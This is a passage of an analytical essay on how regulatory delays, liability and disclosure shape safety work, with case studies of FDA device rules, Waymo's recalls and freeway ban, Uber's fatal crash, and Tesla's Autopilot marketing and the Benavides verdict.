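The same study shows how much liability depends on people finding out about failures. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device report many problems in unpublished summaries, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Problems in the public database were associated with more lawsuits, but those in the unpublished summaries were not. When nobody can find out about a failure, the injured patients bear the cost, much as they would if the firm's contract had made them responsible for it.

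Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that removing a release gate was followed by better safety. When the FDA moved certain low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, into a class that generally needs no clearance, reports of serious harm fell and safety-related patenting rose. Rogers attributes this to the loss of a legal defence. Firms with clearance could tell a court that they had met the regulator's requirements, and without it they had more reason to prevent injuries. The improvement came mostly from larger firms. A later round of deregulation, when firms no longer had this defence to lose, produced no detectable change in safety.

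A gate can therefore raise t while lowering D, and a firm that has passed may have less reason to be careful than it had before. This probably doesn't apply to every gate. Rogers studied established devices whose faults engineers already understood, and argues that relaxing the rules while people are still learning how a device fails can increase the risk. The FDA's most demanding review, which requires clinical evidence, may also find dangers that a lawsuit would reveal only after patients had been hurt.

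### Firms with nothing to sell yet

The model assumes that a firm can spend future income today. But a company whose only product is waiting for approval has no sales to pay for the work needed to get it approved, so it needs money from investors, a parent company or a lender. Rogers cites a survey of 204 device firms, most of them young, that put the average cost of the FDA's ordinary clearance route at $24 million, with a ten-month delay, and that of its most demanding route at $75 million.

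Suppose the firm in the worked example has $10 million and needs investors for the other $20 million of the fix. If investors think the product has a one-in-four chance of ever going on sale, they need at least $80 million back when it does to break even on average. They also have to judge whether the safety work will succeed, and the people who know most about that are the ones asking for the money. Waymo could work for more than a decade before opening to the general public because it had Google's money, but a start-up with cash for 18 months may have to choose whatever passes the gate soonest.

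Rogers' results suggest that this burden keeps firms out. When the FDA moved devices from its strictest class to the middle one, the number of firms submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%. Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%, with no statistically significant increase in reports of serious harm. So a delay that gives a rich firm a reason to do safety work can also keep a poorer one out of the market.

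### Firms with little to lose

Damages also threaten a poor firm less than a rich one, because a court cannot collect money that a firm doesn't have. Economists call a firm that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take up risky activities too often and take too little care.

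Suppose the $100 million of expected harm in the worked example is a 10% chance of a $1 billion accident, which the fix reduces to 4%. A firm with $2 billion would have to pay for the whole accident, so the fix saves it $60 million on average. A firm with $200 million is also legally responsible for all the harm, but it can lose only what it has. The fix reduces its expected loss from $20 million to about $8 million, and it will not spend $30 million to save $12 million. The fix is worthwhile only for a firm with about $500 million or more.

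In the model, this means replacing L with the firm's assets whenever they are smaller than L. An owner can widen the gap between the two by borrowing against the firm's property or by putting a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little. Vitek could not pay the patients who had received its implants, and the company with enough money to pay them was not the manufacturer.

A delay still puts pressure on a firm like this. When hospitals refuse its product, a company with almost no assets loses as many sales as a rich one, and it may need them more. If investors will pay for the safety work, a requirement that only a safer product can meet may do more than the threat of damages to make a small firm careful.

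Governments can also require firms to hold a minimum amount of money or buy liability insurance. Shavell warns that such rules may shut out some firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Insurance makes firms more careful if the insurer can see their precautions, because the insurer can then charge careless firms more. If the insurer can't see them, a careless firm pays the same premium as a careful one and has even less reason to pay for the fix.

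## Automated driving: what Waymo did with the delay

Unlike a start-up, Waymo was not in danger of running out of money before it was allowed to sell its service. Google spent $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from 2009 to 2015, according to a court filing, and Waymo took no outside investment until 2020. It then announced funding rounds of about $3 billion in 2020, $2.5 billion in 2021, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, or roughly $27 billion in all. The money came from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which kept majority ownership, and from outside investors such as Silver Lake, Andreessen Horowitz and T. Rowe Price.

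Neither company publishes how much of this it spent on safety, so better evidence comes from what Waymo tests, when it has taken cars off the road, and how often its cars crash.

### Why proof takes so long

Deaths are so rare per mile that a company must drive a very long way without one before its record is good evidence that its cars are safe. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, calculates how far. If a car's true death rate is r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company that has driven 3/r miles without a death can therefore be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than r.

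American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a firm's cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show that they are no worse than people. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The target rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles in the figures Kalra and Paddock used, so the same calculation for injuries needs only 3.9 million miles. This is why most studies of driverless cars count injuries or crashes.

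Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, each killing one person. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Neither crash suggests bad driving by Waymo, but two deaths against an expected 1.4 are too few to show whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The fleet has grown a lot since then, so the mileage is now much higher.

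Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that adding up the miles treats them as if one unchanging system drove them all. Waymo keeps changing its software, and after each change part of the evidence has to be gathered again. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about 15 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then.

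Starting again from zero after every update would be too strict, because most of the system stays the same and engineers can replay old situations in simulation. But one of Waymo's faults supports Koopman, because millions of safe miles on earlier software could not have ruled it out. Waymo's software has long been designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo told federal regulators, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that this caused no trouble around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

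### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

No company can drive 275 million test miles before each release, so Waymo has to rely on other evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo staff, explains how. It describes a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo's use is a driverless taxi service, so the argument has to cover the driving software, the roadside crews and the remote staff who advise a car in difficulty.

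Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards, such as a sensor failure, come from the design of the car and its equipment. Behavioural hazards, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist, come from how the car drives. In-service operational hazards, such as a passenger leaving a door open, come from running the fleet.

For each layer, Waymo sets acceptance criteria, the conditions that must hold before it considers the remaining risk reasonable. The criteria for driving behaviour account for how badly someone could be hurt, which road user started the conflict, and whether all the car's equipment is working. They also distinguish single events from totals, because a low total can hide one situation that the car handles badly. Waymo keeps assessing a release after it is on the road, checking its earlier predictions against what happens there.

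Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* sets out twelve criteria for reviewing a software release, including cybersecurity, collision avoidance, predicted crash risk and compliance with traffic rules. Checking traffic rules separately makes sense because a car can break them for months without hitting anyone.

These papers show that Waymo has thought carefully about the problem, but they are weak evidence that its cars are safe. Favarò and colleagues call theirs "a methods paper, not a results paper". Leveson, the safety engineer who separates reliability from safety, worries that people who write safety cases tend to collect favourable evidence. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this worry and hope that publishing their method will ease it. It may help a little, but outsiders still can't tell whether Waymo left out a bad result.

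Waymo's own staff decide whether a release passes. According to its recall filings, its Field Safety Committee can keep the cars off certain roads, and its Safety Board decides on recalls. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not approve vehicles before they go on the road, but it investigates afterwards and can force a recall. In 2021, Waymo suggested to the federal government that developers of automated driving begin by certifying their own safety cases.

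California has more power to refuse. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permit for driverless service and can change its terms, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the carrying of passengers. In August 2026, the commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger territory and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). But neither agency routinely approves each software update, so the August 2025 release had to pass only Waymo's own checks.

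### The crash record

In a study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash records from the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Because there were so few serious crashes, the uncertainty range around the 85% figure was wide, from about 39% to 99%. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company has more recently advertised 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes.

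The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to police, 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. The injury figure is very close to the one Waymo now advertises.

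Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven relatively little there, so that figure may be mostly chance.

The two sets of records were hard to compare because driverless car companies had to report very minor incidents, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers first removed duplicates, incidents on private land and cases where the automation was off. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

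The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies would probably have been reported. Those included 64 driverless Waymo crashes. A 68% reduction implies that human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. To erase the difference, the researchers would have had to wrongly leave out about 136 Waymo crashes, more than twice as many as they counted. Some of their judgements were surely debatable, but errors on that scale seem unlikely.

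The study has more important limits in what it covers. Only Waymo volunteered its mileage, so the institute could not work out whether other companies' cars are also safer than human drivers. The accompanying paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), calls reading crash descriptions by hand "unsustainable" as fleets grow. The data also end in 2024, before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The study is good evidence about city driving on older software, but little help in judging the faults that came later.

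### School buses

The school-bus fault would not have shown up in a crash study, because the cars hit nobody. Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known case on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and on 30 October the Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule. The company had installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

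Waymo counted 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools another six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo agreed to a recall in December but refused the suspension, saying it believed the software fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating incidents with Austin school buses on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after Waymo finished installing the fix. Later that month, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car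 near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA is investigating that crash, in which Waymo reported minor injuries.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after the fix, so the fix did not end the problem when Waymo said it would. This does not prove that the fix did nothing. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so most incidents could easily have come afterwards even if they had become much rarer. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the regulator has not published the total number of incidents, which would help settle the question. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

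### Construction zones and the freeway ban

The freeway faults followed a similar course, except that a regulator eventually stopped the service. Waymo described the earlier events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six cases in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to planned closures.

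On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and the Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

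Waymo's cars had more closed-lane incidents in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

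The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". A spokesperson told KQED that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The department will lift the order once Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

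| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had finished loading or unloading | New software, but NHTSA is asking whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Could drive onto a flooded road | Tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim measure |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | New software, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
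| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Could disobey police directing traffic by hand | New software, finished on 6 November |

The figures for the first three recalls come from federal filings, including NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and the November figures come from Rivers. The cars repeated the same behaviour after two of the fixes, which is more worrying than the number of recalls.

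### What the freeway ban has made Waymo do

The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, while still working on the remedy.

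So far the ban has protected road workers mainly by keeping the cars away from them. But some passengers will now take freeway trips with human drivers, who may be more dangerous overall, and nobody outside Waymo has published a freeway comparison good enough to settle whether they are. The ban also gives Waymo a strong reason to find a better fix than the one it installed in June, because freeways make longer trips much quicker and a rival could win the passengers who take them.

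Whether the fix is real depends partly on what the DMV accepts as proof. The rule of three used for deaths also applies here. Waymo had 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. It would need about 11 days of similar driving without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 110 days to show that it had fallen by 90%. In practice it would need more, because several cars sometimes enter the same closure together, so the 11 incidents represent fewer than 11 separate mistakes.

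June showed the risk of relying on a quiet period alone. If the recall documents list every incident since Waymo returned to freeways, the cars went 98 days without one before October. A regulator could reasonably have concluded that the fix had worked. A test that sends the cars towards many different closures, including badly marked ones, would be harder to pass by luck. It would also carry fairly little risk, since specialists could stop the car before it reached any workers.

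### Judging Waymo's response

The November ban is clearly a reliability delay under the six-step test, because the DMV said publicly that it was responding to how the cars drove. The long wait before 2020 is less clear. Regulation can't explain most of it, because Waymo opened first in Arizona, which required much less of driverless car companies than California did. Waymo held the cars back mainly because they could not yet drive well enough without a person. It would have had to do much of the same engineering even if it had cared only about selling driverless rides.

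After the crash record, the strongest point in Waymo's favour is that bad results can stop its service. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving in both April and May, before any public order. But in November, Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes four days after the three cars near Burlingame did so, and according to the public record, the DMV rather than Waymo ended driverless freeway trips in California. Waymo's checks before release also missed the school-bus fault and approved a construction-zone fix that later failed.

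Waymo's taxis have no driver, so the company has little room to shift liability and is the obvious one to sue if a car injures someone. It also owns every car in the recalls, so it can't leave repairs to customers. A firm that sells supervised systems can blame the person at the wheel, which may partly explain why Tesla's history looks so different. Victims may still bear some of the cost, particularly if they settle for too little or can't prove what the software did.

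Waymo's advertising is also better supported than most. The institute's study supports the company's claim about injury crashes, at least for city driving up to 2024. Nobody independent has confirmed the figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Using either number to suggest that Waymo's cars could handle freeway construction zones would be safety marketing.

It is unclear how much of this resulted from the delay, because cheaper sensors and better machine learning would have made Waymo's cars safer anyway, and no similar company worked for as long without facing a delay. In Austin, where Texas authorities could only ask Waymo to stop driving in school districts, it kept going and relied on its fix. When California had the power to stop its freeway trips, Waymo stopped them there and in other states. The two cases differ in other ways, since Waymo may have thought the school-bus risk was smaller,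 or a suspension in Austin more expensive. Still, they suggest that even a well-funded company with a good crash record takes more care when someone else can refuse to let its cars drive.

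## Automated driving: drivers who take the blame, misleading names and withheld facts

A company can sell a driver-assistance system years before its software could drive safely alone, because the person at the wheel is supposed to catch its mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, which no regulator should accept in a driverless taxi. If an attentive driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes, only one gets through every 100,000 miles. The company can blame the remaining crashes on drivers who weren't paying attention.

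Better software doesn't always help. If engineers make it ten times better, it makes a mistake only once every 10,000 miles, and drivers who rarely see a mistake may stop watching closely. If they now catch only 90 of every 100 mistakes, one still gets through every 100,000 miles. These numbers are invented, but psychologists have long known that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. In the incentive model, having a driver to supervise the software ends the maker's delay, and the driver also bears part of the harm.

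### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen by accident as well as on purpose.

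The idea is easy to overuse, since some operators are careless. It fits best when a person takes much more blame than their control over the accident justifies. Judging that means asking what the operator could have done and what the company could have done beforehand.

### Uber's fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash.

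The NTSB also found serious faults in Uber's system. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Once the software detected the emergency, it waited another second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

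Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's case is close to what Elish describes. Vasquez was at fault, but had no say in the staffing, the disabled brakes or the one-second wait, and was the only person to receive a criminal conviction. But Uber bore the commercial consequences. It settled with members of Herzberg's family and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Before it started again, it put a second person back in each car, monitored the crew's attention, left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second wait. Most of these were cheap precautions that Uber could have taken before the crash.

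In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in a deal valuing it at about $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion in 2019. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash surely damaged the unit, but Uber was also losing a lot of money and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for its rides, so safety alone doesn't explain the sale. The delay led to real safety work, but Uber didn't stay in the business long enough to show whether that work would last.

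### What Tesla called its systems

Unlike Uber's drivers, who were employees testing a prototype, Tesla's are customers, and what they expect of the car depends partly on what Tesla told them. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving systems for private cars are both Level 2, so the driver must watch the road throughout. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the car was driving itself and that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The footage later turned out to be staged, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

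California's DMV objected to the names and to a sentence on Tesla's website. From May 2021 the site described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which none of the cars could do. In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had broken state law (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

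The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with its use of the word "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By 17 February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and it avoided the suspension.

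This is safety marketing in the strict sense, because a regulator compared Tesla's claims with what the cars could do and found the claims misleading. The remedy came nearly five years after the first advertisement at issue, and Tesla could comply without changing the software. Clearer names might prevent some crashes by making drivers more careful, but nobody has measured whether they do.

An arbitrator awarded one Tesla customer a full refund of $10,600 for a Full Self-Driving package that never delivered the promised features, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. Other owners have brought class actions. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that there is no proof every class member saw the statement on its website.

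### The Benavides verdict

For years Tesla successfully argued that the driver was responsible. It won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023 and settled several other cases confidentially, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025). Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, and juries may find it easy to blame that driver. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the Benavides case was unusual because the victims were bystanders.

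On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let a jury consider whether Autopilot had a defective design and inadequate warnings. She ruled that a reasonable jury could find Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life" in pursuit of product development and profit (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

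Tesla's share of the compensation was $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for the Benavides estate, according to Insurance Journal. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

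#### Tesla's defence

Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had neither read nor followed Tesla's warnings. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that making firms pay for crashes caused by reckless drivers would discourage them from offering safety features.

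Drivers do sometimes override these systems. In a later crash in Texas, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

The plaintiffs' experts said that Tesla should have limited which roads Autopilot could be used on, fitted a camera to check that the driver was watching, and added automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports the appeal, the Chamber and three other business groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019. They add that braking for objects outside the lane can make a car stop for threats that aren't real and be hit from behind. They call the verdict an "innovation tax" because,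 they argue, Tesla could have reduced its legal exposure by offering no driver assistance.

The argument about braking is fairly strong. The car's data show that it detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 mph a car covers about 91 feet a second, so the software had less than two seconds to react. A hard stop from that speed takes roughly 160 feet, so even immediate braking might only just have worked.

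The other two features would have acted much earlier, and both already existed. General Motors had sold Super Cruise since 2017 with a camera facing the driver and a restriction to mapped motorways. That same year, the NTSB recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check drivers' attention. Although the defence that these features were uncommon in 2019 is true, Tesla had received the advice and could see a competitor following it.

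Whether they would have saved Benavides depends on why McGee looked away. If he would have reached for the phone in any car, Autopilot made little difference. If he did it because he thought the car would drive itself safely, then Tesla's product and advertising helped cause the crash. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* takes the second view, though the site is strongly critical of Tesla.

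The warning about innovation also applies only to some technologies. According to Galasso and Luo, liability discourages a new technology if it is riskier than the old one and encourages it if it is safer. The business groups assume that Autopilot is safer. It may be, but only if the driver's reduced attention doesn't cancel the benefit, which the plaintiffs disputed.

#### How much Tesla may pay

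Tesla has a better case against the punitive damages. Florida law allows them only with proof of something close to criminal recklessness. In *Tesla v. Banner*, an earlier Autopilot case, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them, partly because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers.

State law also limits most punitive awards to three times the compensation. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensation, but the business groups say she should have used only Tesla's one-third share. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia make the same argument in their own brief. They want the appeals court to overturn the whole judgment or, failing that, to remove or reduce the punitive award.

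| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Court applies the limit to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Court removes the punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins the appeal on liability | None | None | None |

Even the largest total equals only about one day of Tesla's 2025 revenue. One such verdict is unlikely to change how the company designs its cars, but repeated verdicts might. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would pay less than the settlement it refused.

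Tesla may also benefit if legislators change the law. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of makers of advanced driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026. Electrek reports that a lobbying firm had recently registered to represent Tesla on this kind of liability.

### The missing crash data

The Benavides case also shows how hard it can be for a victim to find out what the software did. Seconds after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing what its cameras had detected. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it did not have the data. In 2024 the plaintiffs hired a hacker, who found the data in a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, along with proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers.

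Tesla's lawyer told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" but had hidden nothing, and that the data helped its case by showing that McGee had time to react. Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla repay the cost of recovering the data. Electrek reports that in a separate Florida lawsuit over another death, state judge Michael Robinson sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for wilfully or deliberately disregarding two court orders to hand over evidence.

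The public sees even less than the plaintiffs do. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* found that Tesla had blacked out the crash descriptions in 99.9% of its federal safety filings every year since 2019, while GM, Ford and Toyota blacked out almost none. A judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", and the fire truck case was heading for a trial about Tesla's advertising when Tesla settled. Confidential settlements are common and may suit the victims. But when a company also hides its crash descriptions, other drivers can't learn which situations the software handles badly, and fewer victims will learn they have a claim.

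### What Tesla changed

Tesla has done some real engineering in response to crashes and regulators. In 2021, two years after the Key Largo crash, it began using the camera inside the car to check whether drivers were paying attention. In December 2023 it recalled about two million vehicles to add stronger warnings and controls to Autopilot, after NHTSA found that the existing ones might not prevent misuse. Four months later NHTSA began investigating that remedy, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

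But Tesla has also relaxed its demands that drivers using Full Self-Driving keep touching the wheel, and relies more on the cabin camera. In December 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said on X that the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly every American state. Musk's statement also weakens Tesla's argument in court that drivers must always pay attention.

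The driver can't always make up for what the software misses. In 2023 Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. A Tesla on Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2024 into how the system copes with glare, fog and dust, and escalated it in 2026. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, the regulator found further crashes in which the software either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver too late. Tesla said in April 2026 that it had changed the cameras on older cars to deal with the problem. If the change works, the investigation may well have hastened real safety work, but no independent body has yet measured the effect.

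#### Tesla's safety figures

In late 2025 Tesla said on its website that cars using Full Self-Driving went about five million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. This comparison favors Tesla because its cars are newer than average and have better crash-prevention features. Their drivers also choose when to use the system and may switch it off in difficult conditions. A fairer test would compare similar cars on the same roads, as the insurers' study of Waymo tried to do.

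More basically, this figure doesn't show that the car can drive itself, because it measures the software and an attentive person together. In the invented example at the start of this section, the pair let one mistake through every 100,000 miles, although the software alone made one every 1,000. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* cites a Reuters report from May 2026 in which workers who label Tesla's camera footage said they regularly saw the system fail at basic driving tasks. The crash rate can still be low if drivers keep correcting such failures.

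#### The robotaxi service

Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee monitoring the car from the passenger seat. The next month Musk predicted that the service would probably reach about half of the American population by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026) found it far short of that almost a year later. The service expanded to Houston and Dallas in April 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*.

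The slow expansion is unsurprising when nobody in the car can take the blame. Tesla sold Level 2 systems to private owners across the country while still struggling to run taxis in a few cities. The difference suggests that Tesla had relied heavily on the supervising driver, though permits and the cost of running a fleet also slow a taxi company.

In a lawsuit filed in 2026, Javier Medrano makes allegations about how Tesla prepared the Houston service. He managed people testing Full Self-Driving there until May 2025, and says he became responsible for 38 of them, although his superior had set the limit at 15. He alleges that he was so overworked that he handled one crash report while half asleep and gave the operator unsafe advice, and that Tesla fired him for raising the problem. These are one side's claims, and Medrano is seeking damages and his job back. Tesla's staffing records and internal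 messages could confirm or refute them. If he is right, Tesla economised on the people who were supposed to catch the software's mistakes before the public encountered them.

### Cruise and the pedestrian

General Motors had been more careful than Tesla with Super Cruise, but Kyle Vogt, the chief executive of its driverless taxi company, Cruise, was in a hurry to set up in cities across the country before Waymo could. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reports that GM executives questioned whether Cruise's procedures were good enough, and that some staff wanted fewer cars in parts of San Francisco. Vogt dismissed the concerns, according to people familiar with the discussions.

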